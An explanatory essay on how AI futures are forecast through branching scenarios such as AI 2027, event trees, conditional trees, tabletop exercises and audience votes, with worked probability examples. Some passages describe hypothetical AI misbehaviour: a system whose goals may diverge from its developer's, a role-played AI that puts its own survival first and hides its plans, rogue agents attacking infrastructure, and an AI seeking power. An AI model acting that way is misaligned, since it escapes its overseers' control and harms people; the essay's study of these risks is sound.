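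The staff drafted each scenario year by year, and related scenarios had the same opening up to the event that separated them. Two of them include the same large training run in 2027. In "A Bright Winter" the results are disappointing, and developers stop training larger models. In "Decentralised Mayhem" the results are better, but cyberattacks then slow progress.

Twenty experts from universities, civil society and government reviewed the drafts in writing and in online discussions. The Centre says it borrowed elements of the Delphi method, but it does not describe the experts giving anonymous ratings and then revising them. The experts' comments changed the branches. The arms-race story originally led to open conflict, and the staff added a second ending in which the rivalry lasts for years without open conflict.

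The Centre decided against giving the scenarios probabilities because it wanted policymakers to take each one seriously. In the slowest group of scenarios, the computing power used in the largest training run initially grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, compared with 3.5 in the fastest. The scenarios also include yearly scores on RE-Bench, a test by METR that compares AI systems with human experts on seven machine-learning research tasks. Readers can use these figures to check which scenario the world most resembles, but the Centre presents them as illustrations, not predictions.

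### Writing forward to a decision

The best-known scenario of the second kind is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. Its four writers, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote the story one period at a time, beginning with the period up to mid-2025, without aiming for a particular ending. Then they discarded the draft and started again. They drew on more than a dozen tabletop exercises in which people played the companies and governments involved.

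The story splits when OpenBrain, a fictional American company, must decide whether to keep using an AI system called Agent-4. The system is making OpenBrain's research 50 times faster, but the company cannot tell whether Agent-4 shares its goals. A Chinese competitor is two months behind. OpenBrain may lose control of Agent-4 if it carries on, or lose its lead if it shuts the system down. It carries on in the "race" ending and holds back in the "slowdown" ending.

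The writers finished the race ending first and added the slowdown later as a more hopeful alternative. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a critique by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the race the only realistic path and says that the slowdown depends on wildly optimistic miracles. The writers concede that the slowdown makes optimistic technical assumptions. Nobody involved claimed that the two endings were equally likely, although presenting them side by side makes them look that way.

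According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, hundreds of people reviewed the text, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, and Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic. The company FutureSearch made independent forecasts of timelines, revenue and the speed of progress. The project also offered $100 to anyone who found an error, at least $250 to anyone who changed the team's mind on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario. The text did not go through journal review, and readers have argued about whether it should have.

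The two projects were not independent. Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland were among the Centre's 20 experts, at least one other person reviewed both sets of scenarios, and the Centre generally took *AI 2027*'s projections of computing power as an upper limit. If both projects describe the same development, their agreement is weaker evidence for it than agreement between two independent teams would be.

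The probabilities behind *AI 2027* are in the research published with it, not in the story. Many readers took the title to mean that the writers expected AGI in 2027. In November 2025 the AI Futures Project added a note that 2027 had been the single year they thought most likely and that their medians were somewhat later. In a reply to a reader on the project's blog, Kokotajlo gave his median as 2028 and recalled Lifland's as 2030 or 2032.

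The most likely year can easily come before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, with the rest spread thinly over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2029, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%.

### The arithmetic of an event tree

A branching scenario becomes an event tree once each branch has a probability. Each of these is conditional on everything that has already happened in the story, and multiplying them gives the probability of the whole path. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that AI automates most AI research by 2030. If it does, there is a 0.4 chance that the United States and China start rival crash programmes, and if they do, a 0.3 chance that they later sign a treaty:

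0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06

Someone who puts each branch 0.1 higher gets 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12, twice as much. Two experts could discuss the story step by step, differ by only 0.1 each time, and not notice that one thinks the whole path is twice as likely as the other does. The ratio between their estimates usually grows as a story gets longer.

The probability of a path also differs from the probability of its ending, because other paths can lead to the same ending. If research is automated but there are no crash programmes, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, the chance of a treaty might be 0.2. If research is not automated, which has a probability of 0.5, the chance might be 0.1. These routes add 0.06 and 0.05 to the original story's 0.06, so the chance of a treaty by any route is 0.17. The original story accounts for only about a third of that, so showing that the story is improbable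 does not show that a treaty is improbable.

Writing forward can also miss the most likely path. Suppose the first split is 60–40. After the likelier branch, the story can continue in three ways, with chances of 40%, 30% and 30%. After the other branch, one continuation has a 90% chance. A writer who always picks the most likely next step reaches a path with a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, although another path has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Starting again from scratch, as *AI 2027* did, gives writers a chance to notice the likelier path.

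### Conditional trees

Event trees can have thousands of branches, so it helps to know which ones are worth asking about. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a method for finding them. They started with an "ultimate question", whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and looked for earlier events, or indicators, that would change people's answers most if they happened.

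The Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee gave a probability for the ultimate question and suggested events, at least 10% likely, that would raise that probability a lot. They chose the best event, estimated how much it would change their forecast, and then did the same for later dates, initially 2050 and 2070. Interviewees could win $1,000 for producing one of the most valuable questions. The institute's staff turned the suggestions into 75 questions with clear rules for settling them.

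To rank an indicator, a forecaster gives three numbers: her current forecast, the chance of the indicator, and what her forecast would be if it occurred. Suppose these are 20%, 25% and 50%. Because her possible revisions have to average out to her current forecast, these numbers fix what she would say if the indicator did not occur:

(0.20 − 0.25 × 0.50) ÷ 0.75 = 0.10

If she had said 90% instead of 50%, the indicator alone would have contributed 22.5 percentage points to a forecast of 20%, which is impossible. The survey checked for answers like this and asked people to correct them.

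If she is calibrated, her expected Brier score is now 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. After she learns whether the indicator occurred, it will be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 a quarter of the time and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 otherwise, an average of 0.13. Learning the answer therefore improves her expected score by 0.03. An indicator that would change her forecast much more, but that she thinks is very unlikely to occur, could improve her expected score by less.

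McCaslin and colleagues used a logarithmic measure of uncertainty instead of the Brier score:

uncertainty = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

They reported the share of a forecaster's uncertainty that she expects an answer to remove, which is about 17% in this example. The choice of measure matters when probabilities are very small. One superforecaster gave extinction a 0.1% chance but would have raised it to 10% after an event he or she thought 0.5% likely. Learning whether that event happens would remove 25% of this person's uncertainty by the logarithmic measure but only 5% by the Brier score.

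The last step is to arrange the best questions in a tree. Four yes-or-no questions make 16 combinations, and the team asked superforecasters how likely each combination was and how likely extinction would be under that combination. The team could not multiply the separate answers, because two warning signs may largely repeat the same information.

### What the study of AI risk found

Eight superforecasters and 11 experts rated the questions that had passed a quick first screening. On average, the superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.25%, and the experts put it at 16.8%. The superforecasters also rated popular questions about AI from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. For questions due to resolve by 2030, they judged those from the interviews nine times as informative on average as the popular ones (p = 0.025). The ratio was eleven for later questions, but with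 so few people that result could be chance (p = 0.10).

The comparison somewhat favours the interviews. The same eight superforecasters had helped to screen the interview questions, while the popular questions were those with the most users, on sites that weren't looking for indicators of extinction. The screening was also unreliable, since it rejected the question that superforecasters eventually rated highest. That question asked whether AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050 and the world would fail to respond effectively. Even this question removed only 6.3% of their uncertainty on average.

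For 2030, both groups ranked first a question about AI systems depriving many people of basic rights or services, for example by keeping at least 5% of a country's adults from voting. Among superforecasters, it ranked first largely because of the one person with the 25% figure, who raised the average to 3.55%. The other seven averaged about 0.5%. None of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant.

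The two groups responded differently to some of the same events. If no AGI is demonstrably under human control by 2070, the experts would raise their forecast of extinction by half on average, and the superforecasters would lower theirs by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took this as a sign that there was no AGI at all. The experts also expected to learn roughly nine times as much from questions about 2050–2070 as from those about 2030, so the events of this decade may not change their minds much.

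Seven superforecasters filled in the full tree. Their forecast of extinction would be 10.7 times as high if all four warning signs appeared and would fall to about a third if none did. Their average forecast had risen from 0.25% to 0.94% since the first survey, because two of them had roughly quadrupled theirs. The cause could have been thinking through 16 scenarios, or news, since at least seven months had passed. The experts never rated the combinations, so the diagram for their group shows separate questions side by side rather than a true tree.

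All these rankings depend on people predicting how they would revise their own forecasts. The team wants to check in 2030 whether forecasters update as they said they would. Since August 2024, a public series, Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), has invited anyone to forecast some of the questions. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests comparing opinions by filling in another person's tree with your own probabilities, which shows whether you disagree about the numbers or would have chosen different branches.

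### Should a scenario have a probability?

Sarma and colleagues advise officials to use forecasts of AGI to structure scenarios, not as exact estimates to plan around. They point out that military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. They also argue that an official learns little from a 20% chance of some event, because the figure leaves out whether any action would change that chance. They would prefer forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how timelines would change under a different investment policy. Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* starts from the more pessimistic view that neither expertise nor forecasting methods give reliable predictions about AI, and proposes scenario planning as a complement.

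Forecasters reply that nobody can score a scenario without a probability. Suppose a think tank publishes ten scenarios and history turns out much like the seventh. The think tank would deserve credit if it had given that scenario a 40% chance, but not if it had given it 2%. Without probabilities, it can claim success whatever happens.

Scenarios with dates can be partly checked against events. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* checks a story about AI that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. He predicted American restrictions on chip exports to China for mid-2024 and AI's first win over humans at the board game Diplomacy for 2025, but both happened in late 2022. A reader can count hits and misses, but can't check calibration without knowing how sure Kokotajlo was of each claim.

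Writers who decline to give probabilities tend to use them anyway. The Centre for Future Generations discarded combinations it found implausible, which means it had some minimum probability in mind. Cass-Beggs and da Mota invite readers to set aside the likelihood of scenarios and ask "What if they occurred?" But they also call a complete stall in AI progress unlikely, and urge governments to prepare for superintelligence within five years because current progress makes it credible. A rough probability would at least let others disagree with them precisely. The Centre's *The closing window for AI governance* calls for pairing scenario exercises with specific, quantified projections, so the Centre seems to accept part of this argument.

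How much a scenario's probability matters depends on the decision. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent a $200 billion loss if the scenario came true. It is worth buying if the probability is above 0.5%, so planners don't need to settle whether it is 6% or 12%. If the precaution costs $20 billion, the threshold is 10%, and the choice between 6% and 12% determines whether to buy it. Sarma and colleagues' advice works best for cheap precautions against very large losses, while governments that must choose between expensive precautions need the probabilities.

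Conditional forecasts only partly address the complaint that a probability alone is no guide to action, because an indicator may be a sign of danger without causing it. One question in the study is whether developers will have to shut down an expensive AI system after it tries to gain power. Both groups would be more worried if this happened. But a law against shutting systems down would prevent this indicator without removing the danger. To guide policy, a forecaster has to estimate what would happen if the government acted, which is harder than estimating which events tend to occur together.

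### Testing a policy against a scenario

Governments mostly use scenarios to test whether their plans would work in several different futures. The British Government Office for Science wrote five for this purpose and updated them in June 2026, in *AI Scenarios 2030*. The five may not be equally likely and don't cover everything that could happen, so a plan that works in four of them doesn't thereby have an 80% chance of success. The test is still useful if it shows why the plan fails in the fifth.

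AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes testing a policy by trying to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. The writer has to keep asking what happens next and whether each government and company is acting in its own interest. This can expose weaknesses in a plan that sounds sensible, such as retraining office workers, because the writer has to name the jobs they would move into and explain why AI could not soon do those as well.

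The project's staff ran into this kind of problem in one of their own scenarios. They wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before either had a system better than the best human programmers. Each side would need a way to check that the other was complying, and much of the technology did not exist. They went back and added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and this work became a higher priority in their actual policy proposals.

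One reader objected that real leaders often act on pride or impulse, so a story in which everyone follows their interests could mislead. Kokotajlo answered that he uses the assumption only as a check. If a plan works only when a major government acts against its own interests, its supporters should explain why that government would do so.

A policy can fail this test because the scenario lacks the conditions in which it would help. In *AI 2027*, making companies legally liable for harm does almost nothing when OpenBrain must decide about Agent-4. If the main danger were criminals misusing AI products, courts would still be working and liability could make companies more careful. The AI Futures Project accepts this, and suggests that supporters of a modest policy describe a future in which it matters and then ask how likely that future is. It also warns that writers can become too attached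 to one detailed story, and says a good policy should work in many other plausible worlds.

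## What happens in a tabletop exercise about AI?

In a tabletop exercise, the players decide how a scenario unfolds. A facilitator describes a situation, participants act as the governments, companies or officials involved, and an adjudication procedure determines what follows from their moves. Armed forces have long used such games for training and planning, and the largest can take a year to prepare and more than a week to play. Three well-known series of exercises about AI use sessions of two to four hours, and they differ in how much the players can change.

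### Playing a race between states and companies

Intelligence Rising simulates competition between governments and AI developers. It grew out of a three-person role-play at Oxford in 2017 that "did not end well", according to the *Intelligence Rising* page of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Shahar Avin and others at CSER turned the idea into a game.

A session starts with a briefing. The facilitator explains the rules, and the players form four teams, usually of two or three people. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. In the opening slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the organisers ask players to behave as their assigned government or company might.

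Each team has a budget, a capacity for AI research and scores for "hard power" (military strength), "soft power" (influence) and "cyber power". A diagram called the technology tree shows which advances in AI make others possible. Its top level is radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

Each turn represents two years. The teams negotiate, and then each team chooses up to two policy actions, described in its own words, and divides its researchers among the projects on the tree. With only two actions, a president who wants to win re-election, contain China and regulate AI has to neglect something. Teams can keep their choices secret. For example, the Chinese government might launch a hidden operation to copy Alphabet's research while Alphabet opens research centres in Europe. Once every team has chosen, the facilitator resolves their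 moves together and describes the new state of the world.

New AI products create problems such as disinformation and unemployment, which reduce "global stability" if nobody addresses them. After five to seven turns, the game usually ends with one or more teams ready to deploy radically transformative AI. The facilitator almost always offers them the chance to hold back for safety reasons. If they go ahead, a dice roll helps determine whether the system is safe. The session closes with a summary of what happened.

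### What the facilitators learnt from 43 games

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) examines 43 games from September 2020 to July 2024. The data are mainly the recollections of three facilitators, Ross Gruetzemacher, Avin and James Fox. After each game, the facilitator was supposed to fill in a form describing the main events and rating eleven themes, such as espionage, but the team has forms for only 17 games. For about a quarter of the games, the facilitator also wrote a report for the client.

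The fourth author, Alexander Saeri, gave the three facilitators their own forms to reread. Each facilitator then separately listed what policymakers should know, what kept happening in the games and how his views had changed. Saeri led a session in which the facilitators grouped their answers into themes.

In the games, companies almost always raced one another when research was public, and they usually sided with their own governments. Teams often stole AI models or research secrets. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying radically transformative AI. Teams rarely agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, and when they did, at least one party usually broke the agreement. No team delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, although many players knew about the risks.

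The facilitators changed their minds too. They became much more worried that an AI race could lead to war, and more willing to accept a Chinese victory in such a race, especially if an agreement protected the independence of Western states. They didn't give probabilities, so we can't measure how far their views moved or score the revision later.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge the study's limits. The three facilitators designed the game, ran it and wrote about it, and they exchanged lessons between games, so their recollections are not independent. The players were mostly young, educated and well-off people from Europe and North America. At least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Such players may make more realistic moves, but many will have read the same arguments about AI races. Forms cover only 40% of the games,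 so claims that something happened "often" or "usually" also depend heavily on memory, and a game that ended in nuclear war is easier to remember than one that ended uneventfully.

### A player for the AI

The AI Futures Project has run its exercise more than 30 times, with 8 to 14 people in each four-hour session. The exercise starts in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* scenario, when an American company has built an AI system that outperforms the best human programmers and China has stolen a copy. The project's staff start there because they find later events much harder to predict, since governments would begin to consider extreme measures.

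In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes a session in which he played the AI. Others played the US president and his chief of staff, and one man represented everyone working on AI safety. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, during which the AI became more capable at the pace described in *AI 2027*. Adler rolled dice to determine his character's values. It would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity, though it was not malicious.

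A person playing the AI can make it bargain, hide its plans or exploit a quarrel between governments. A single safety roll can't represent any of these. But the player has to invent a superintelligence's plans, and Adler thinks his were probably worse than a real one's would be. A facilitator can compensate by letting the AI's plans succeed more easily, but has to guess by how much.

Most runs end with superintelligence, which follows human intentions in some of them. Every run has included cyberattacks, some have included an invasion of Taiwan, and a few have escalated into a world war. The exercise takes its pace of AI progress from *AI 2027*, so reaching superintelligence in most runs is not evidence that it will arrive soon.

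### A committee in a crisis

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one of RAND's Day After AGI exercises. Ten to 16 people play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. A session takes two hours and requires no preparation.

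In the first turn, an expert briefs the committee on a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. The participants discuss their aims and options, then recommend a response. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading around the world. After they discuss what to do next, the facilitator asks what they now think of their first response. In some runs, the group also works backwards to consider what could have prevented the crisis.

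In all four runs, the advice depended on whom the participants blamed. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to cooperate with China at once to lock down networks. The United States could hardly do both, so participants asked for faster ways to trace an attack. They also looked for measures that would make sense in either case, such as isolating suspect data centres.

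Of the 50 participants who advised the imaginary president, 17 were current or former members of government, and 11 of those were in the fourth run. The other 33 participants were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, report on six runs of an exercise about another crisis. China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year, and then an American company claims to have built it already and asks for government support. Participants who thought the first country to have AGI would gain an advantage favoured a more aggressive response. Those who worried more about safety were more willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with China.

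*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, April 2026) reports ten runs with 119 participants. The scenario was a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus, while states and other groups raced to acquire similar weapons. After two hours in this scenario, participants gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. Those who had faced the cyberattack instead asked for rapid analysis of AI systems and cyberattacks. Because the priorities varied with the scenario, they don't show which danger a government should prepare for first.

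### Adjudication by facilitator, rules and dice

Suppose the players acting as the American government try to nationalise an AI company. The simplest procedure is to let the facilitator decide whether they succeed. Players can then attempt anything, and the facilitator can consider details that no rulebook covers, such as the mood in Congress. But another facilitator might decide differently, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that their facilitators varied in how they handled nationalisation. Some wargames leave such decisions to a separate group of adjudicators, called a white cell. Organisers can also let the participants vote.

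Written rules make runs more consistent. CSER also found that they let a wider range of people take part and required less expertise from the facilitator. But rules build the designers' beliefs into the results. In Intelligence Rising, an American team that tries to nationalise a company has to pass an extra test, which represents opposition in Congress or the courts. The study then lists easier nationalisation in China as a recurring trend. The designers also arranged for companies to race ahead unless governments acted early, and governments usually fell behind. The rules made this result likely, but players could have prevented it by acting sooner, so it also reflects their choices.

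Dice add luck and stop the facilitator from steering every outcome, but somebody still has to set the odds. If a facilitator requires at least 7 on a ten-sided die, the nationalisation has a 40% chance of success. A more optimistic facilitator who requires at least 5 gives it a 60% chance. Over many games, nationalisation would succeed 50% more often under the second facilitator, even if the players did the same things.

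The odds matter most at the end of Intelligence Rising, when each team that deploys radically transformative AI rolls separately for safety. One failure is enough to rule out a good ending. If each system has an 80% chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending is 80% with one team, 64% with two and 51% with three. The risk rises with the number of teams because, under the rules, one unsafe system ruins things for everyone. Playing the game doesn't test whether that would be true in reality.

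RAND avoids most of these choices by writing the second turn in advance. Even a committee that orders a shutdown of computer networks in the first turn learns in the second that the AI agents have spread. Every group faces the same crisis, which makes their discussions easier to compare, but no group can find out where its own advice would have led.

### What organisers can record

An exercise can produce a record of what players did, why they did it and what they expected to happen. Of these, Intelligence Rising is best suited to recording what players did, because teams have to commit to specific actions each turn. A complete log of those actions would let someone else count how often a team attacked the leader, without relying on the facilitators' memories.

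RAND concentrates on the reasons behind participants' advice. Dedicated notetakers record the issues participants argue about and the capabilities they ask for, including ones they only imply. Analysts who watched the session then pick out the judgments on which the advice depended. These judgments, such as who launched the attack, resemble cruxes. But deciding what a discussion implied requires interpretation, so two analysts working separately from the same notes might produce different lists.

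Comparing players' forecasts from before and after an exercise would show whether it had changed their minds. CSER says it surveys Intelligence Rising's players before and after the game, but does not say whether the surveys collect probabilities. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the evaluation based on surveys and interviews as forthcoming. Their impression is that players can change their beliefs a great deal, especially about whether AI could transform society. In the procedure Smith and colleagues describe, participants are asked to reconsider their advice but not to give numerical forecasts. Neither the AI Futures Project's description of its exercise nor Adler's account mentions numerical forecasts.

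Adding forecasts to the exercise would take a few minutes. Players could privately write down the chance that the United States and China will sign a binding agreement to limit AI training by the end of 2030, before the briefing and again after the debriefing. If the median fell from 20% to 10%, the organisers would know the session had made players more pessimistic, and in 2031 they could score both sets of answers. Comparing the players with a second group that only read the scenario would show how much of the change came from playing.

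### Why more runs help only so far

RAND had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times when it published its first report on the exercises, according to Rich Girven, one of the organisers. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now reports hundreds of simulations. Girven writes that the goal is "not prediction but preparedness", but he also describes the runs as a growing empirical base. Smith and colleagues hope that enough runs of a single scenario will eventually let them judge which policies are best.

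More runs do give a better picture of what people like these participants do in a given exercise. They are much less useful for predicting the world, because all the runs share whatever is wrong with the design. If the remaining differences between runs are due to independent chance, then

expected squared error of the average = shared error² + variance between runs ÷ number of runs

Suppose an exercise is used to estimate when the first treaty on AI will be signed. Its assumptions make the estimate from every run three years too early, and luck and the choice of players add random variation with a standard deviation of three years. The typical error is then 4.2 years for one run, 3.1 for the average of ten and 3.0 for the average of 43, and more runs can't bring it below three.

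The players are one source of error shared across games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in the games China tended to act more consistently than the United States and took safety at least as seriously. But the people playing China were mostly Americans and Europeans, who seemed less comfortable in the role, and the facilitators doubt that even a confident portrayal is necessarily accurate. Similar players would probably portray China the same way in another 43 games, even if the real China would act differently.

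Comparing different series of exercises helps, provided that they are independent. Matt Chessen, a co-author of two of the RAND reports, also reviewed *AI 2027*, so these organisers have had some influence on each other. Gruetzemacher and colleagues would like other teams to design and run their own exercises, and to try them in other parts of the world.

Playing again also can't reveal that the scenario is wrong. The designers of Intelligence Rising made AI progress faster than their own median forecasts, partly so that players would take rapid change seriously. By 2024, they had concluded that the game's pace was closer to reality than their forecasts had been. They learnt this by watching real AI systems improve, not by running the game.

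### Finding moves that nobody had considered

Organisers have a better case when they use exercises to discover possibilities. Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped to run crisis games during the Cold War, pointed out that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them. An opponent with different aims may think of them. In one game of Intelligence Rising, the American and Chinese governments agreed to stop Alphabet and Tencent from developing more capable AI, and realised only afterwards that other companies would carry on. One run is enough to expose a loophole like this, and a lawyer can then check whether a real draft treaty has the same one.

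Exercises can also show how separate advantages interact. In the later stages of Intelligence Rising, one alliance often led in AI research while the other led in cyber power. The second could then steal what the first had built, which might undo years of strategy in a single turn. Players can find gaps in the game as well as in their own plans. One participant's interest in computing power led the designers to add a rule for it.

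A participant in two of the AI Futures exercises said they ended in opposite ways. In the first, the American government was unusually competent and unusually worried about AI. It led an international agreement to pause development, and the humans won easily. In the second, China's government was the competent and worried one, and the AI systems won easily. The participant attributed the difference to bargaining power. The United States had more computing power and international influence, so it was able to race, and China was glad to accept almost any pause that gave it a share of the benefits. China had nothing comparable to offer an American government that was ahead and did not fear losing control of AI.

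Two games can't establish that this explanation is right. If humans had an even chance of winning in both versions, the results would come out this way a quarter of the time. The AI's goals came from a random draw, and Kokotajlo thought the Chinese team could have played more aggressively. The second game also began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to negotiate. But arms control specialists can assess the argument about bargaining power without knowing how often it decides a game. The organisers could also start the next game two years earlier to see whether China finds something to offer.

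## What can an audience vote say about how AI will turn out?

A debate or live show can put a question about AI to thousands of people at once, whereas a tabletop exercise has a dozen or so players. The result shows what share of voters chose each answer, not how likely that answer is to be right. A vote can still help with forecasting if the organiser asks what will happen rather than what people want, and if some voters know something relevant.

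### What should happen, what will happen and how likely it is

A conference organiser polling the audience about a treaty to limit the training of large AI models could ask whether governments should sign one by 2030, whether they will, or how likely they are to. The "should" question measures preference, since someone who badly wants a treaty may still think it hopeless. The "will" question elicits a prediction, but if people vote for whichever outcome they think more likely, their votes show only whether each person's probability is above or below 50%. The "how likely" question produces numbers that the organiser can average and later score.

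Three audiences of 100 people show how far a vote share can be from a probability:

| What the audience believes | Votes for "yes" | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 think the event 60% likely | 100 | 60% |
| 60 think it 90% likely, 40 think it 10% likely | 60 | 58% |
| 40 think it 90% likely, 60 think it 45% likely | 40 | 63% |

The top two audiences have almost the same mean probability, but one is unanimous and the other is split. The bottom audience votes "no" although it has the highest mean of the three.

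Votes are least informative about unlikely disasters. If everyone in the audience gives an AI catastrophe a 20% chance, nobody will vote that it will happen, and a reporter could write that the audience unanimously dismissed the danger. Offering more answers doesn't solve this problem. If everyone gives three outcomes chances of 40%, 30% and 30%, they will all vote for the first, even though they think it probably won't happen.

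### Letting the audience choose the story

In an audience-voted scenario, a host describes a situation and lists options, and the option with the most votes becomes the next scene. The Exponent, a student newspaper at Baldwin Wallace University in Ohio, describes plans for a live-streamed play of this kind, *obedience.exe*. A group of students finds an artificial lifeform at a time when such things are illegal, and viewers vote on what they want to do. The votes show what viewers would like to do or see.

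A host who wanted a forecast could ask the audience which option is most likely at each branch point, but the resulting story could still be improbable. If there are five branch points and everyone thinks the leading option at each is 60% likely, the whole story has a probability of only 0.6⁵, or about 8%, by the audience's own estimates. The audience also never sees the less likely branches, which may be the ones that governments most need to prepare for. The host could instead collect probabilities and pick each branch at random, weighted by their mean, so that an option with a mean probability of 30% would come up in about three sessions out of ten.

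No published work seems to have scored an audience-voted AI scenario against later events. Vote shares alone are not enough to calculate a Brier score.

### Arguments, estimates and dice

Matrix games are wargames in which players argue about whether a move would work. *Kazhdyy Gorod*, an introductory game about unrest in an imaginary former Soviet republic, traces the method to Chris Engle, who published it in the United States in 1992. A player announces an action, its intended result, and reasons it would succeed. The other players then give reasons it might fail.

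In one example from the rules, the police chief wants to disperse protesters and gives four good reasons why he can. His opponents offer two objections, which the facilitator counts as only one. The chief therefore adds 3 to his roll of two dice and succeeds with a total of 7 or more. The bonus raises his chance of success from 58% to 92%. Its first point adds 14 percentage points and its third only 8, so the same argument is worth less to a player who is already likely to succeed.

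The facilitator sets the odds in that example, as in the Baltic crisis game described in George Mason University's *Game Instructions* (2018). But the group can also set them. Training magazine's *Use Matrix Games in Training* suggests that the facilitator poll the group on the likelihood of success and then roll dice. A more careful version comes from Mouat (2020), in *Practical Advice on Matrix Games*, who is a British army officer and has run such games since 1988. For policy games, he recommends this procedure:

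1. The players argue for and against the move.
2. Everyone present, including people without a role, privately picks a card showing a probability of success, without further discussion.
3. They all reveal their cards at the same time.
4. The facilitator takes the median or the most common card, and percentage dice decide whether the move succeeds.

The median and the most common card can produce very different odds. Suppose a team tries to steal a rival company's AI model, and seven people play cards of 10%, 10%, 10%, 50%, 70%, 90% and 90%. The theft's chance of success is 10% by the most common card and 50% by the median. Mouat prefers either to the mean because they are quicker to find.

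The Game Crafter's *MaGCK Deck 1* is a set of probability cards with seven values: 0%, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% and 100%. Having so few values prevents arguments over single percentage points. But a player who gives an AI disaster a 2% chance has to choose between the 10% card and the 0% card, which is marked "impossible". The deck also labels 50% "probable", which many people would take to mean more than an even chance.

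For audiences that refuse to use dice, Mouat suggests a show of hands in which the most senior people vote last and a majority decides. Under this rule, a move that everyone thinks is 60% likely to work always succeeds, whereas with dice it would fail four times in ten, and a move that everyone thinks is 40% likely to work never succeeds. He also describes a version with a "not sure" card. A narrow win with few unsure votes suggests that the action is divisive and could provoke a backlash later in the game.

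All these methods depend on honest estimates. Competitive players may "vote for themselves", for instance by giving a rival's move a lower chance than they think it has. Mouat suggests that organisers may have to stop players from voting on their own moves and watch how direct rivals vote. Jones, in *Expressing Uncertainty*, notes that players may also hide how uncertain they are. Even honest estimates concern moves in an imaginary world, so real events can't prove them right or wrong. To get a scorable forecast, the organiser would have to ask a separate question about the real world.

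### The Munk Debate of 2023

The best-known audience vote on AI took place in Toronto on 22 June 2023 at the Munk Debates, a public debate series. The resolution was that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it.

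*Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023) reports that 67% of the audience supported the resolution before the debate, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers asked people to vote by email. A reader commented on the article that the final result was 64% for and 36% against. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing and a win for the opponents. The series gives victory to the side that gains support, so the opponents won even though almost two-thirds of voters still supported the resolution.

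In a later notice, Munk Debates (2023) reported that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but that figure is a net swing, which doesn't show how many people changed sides. Out of every 100 people, three may have switched to "no" and nobody to "yes", or 36 may have switched to "no" and 33 to "yes". The totals would be the same, but in the second case 69 people would have changed their minds.

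Both calculations assume that the same people voted twice. von Wendt points out that no outsider knows how many people answered the email. If half of the original "yes" voters and 57% of the original "no" voters replied, support would have fallen from 67% to 64% without anyone changing their mind. So we can't tell whether the debate persuaded anybody.

Even a perfect count would have measured opinion rather than given a forecast, because the resolution had no date and "poses an existential threat" does not correspond to any particular probability. One person may well call a 2% chance of human extinction a threat, while another may reserve the word for dangers above 50%. The vote therefore could not show where the audience stood between Tegmark's estimate and LeCun's. According to von Wendt's summary, Tegmark thought the risk was above 10%, while LeCun thought it was about as small as the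 risk of an asteroid wiping us out, which Tegmark put at 1 in 100 million.

People can easily mistake an audience's answer for a forecast about something else, as a correction in the comments shows. Von Wendt first wrote that Bengio put the existential risk at 10–50%. A commenter, evidently Bengio himself, replied that the figure concerned the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop, most of whom knew little about AI safety.

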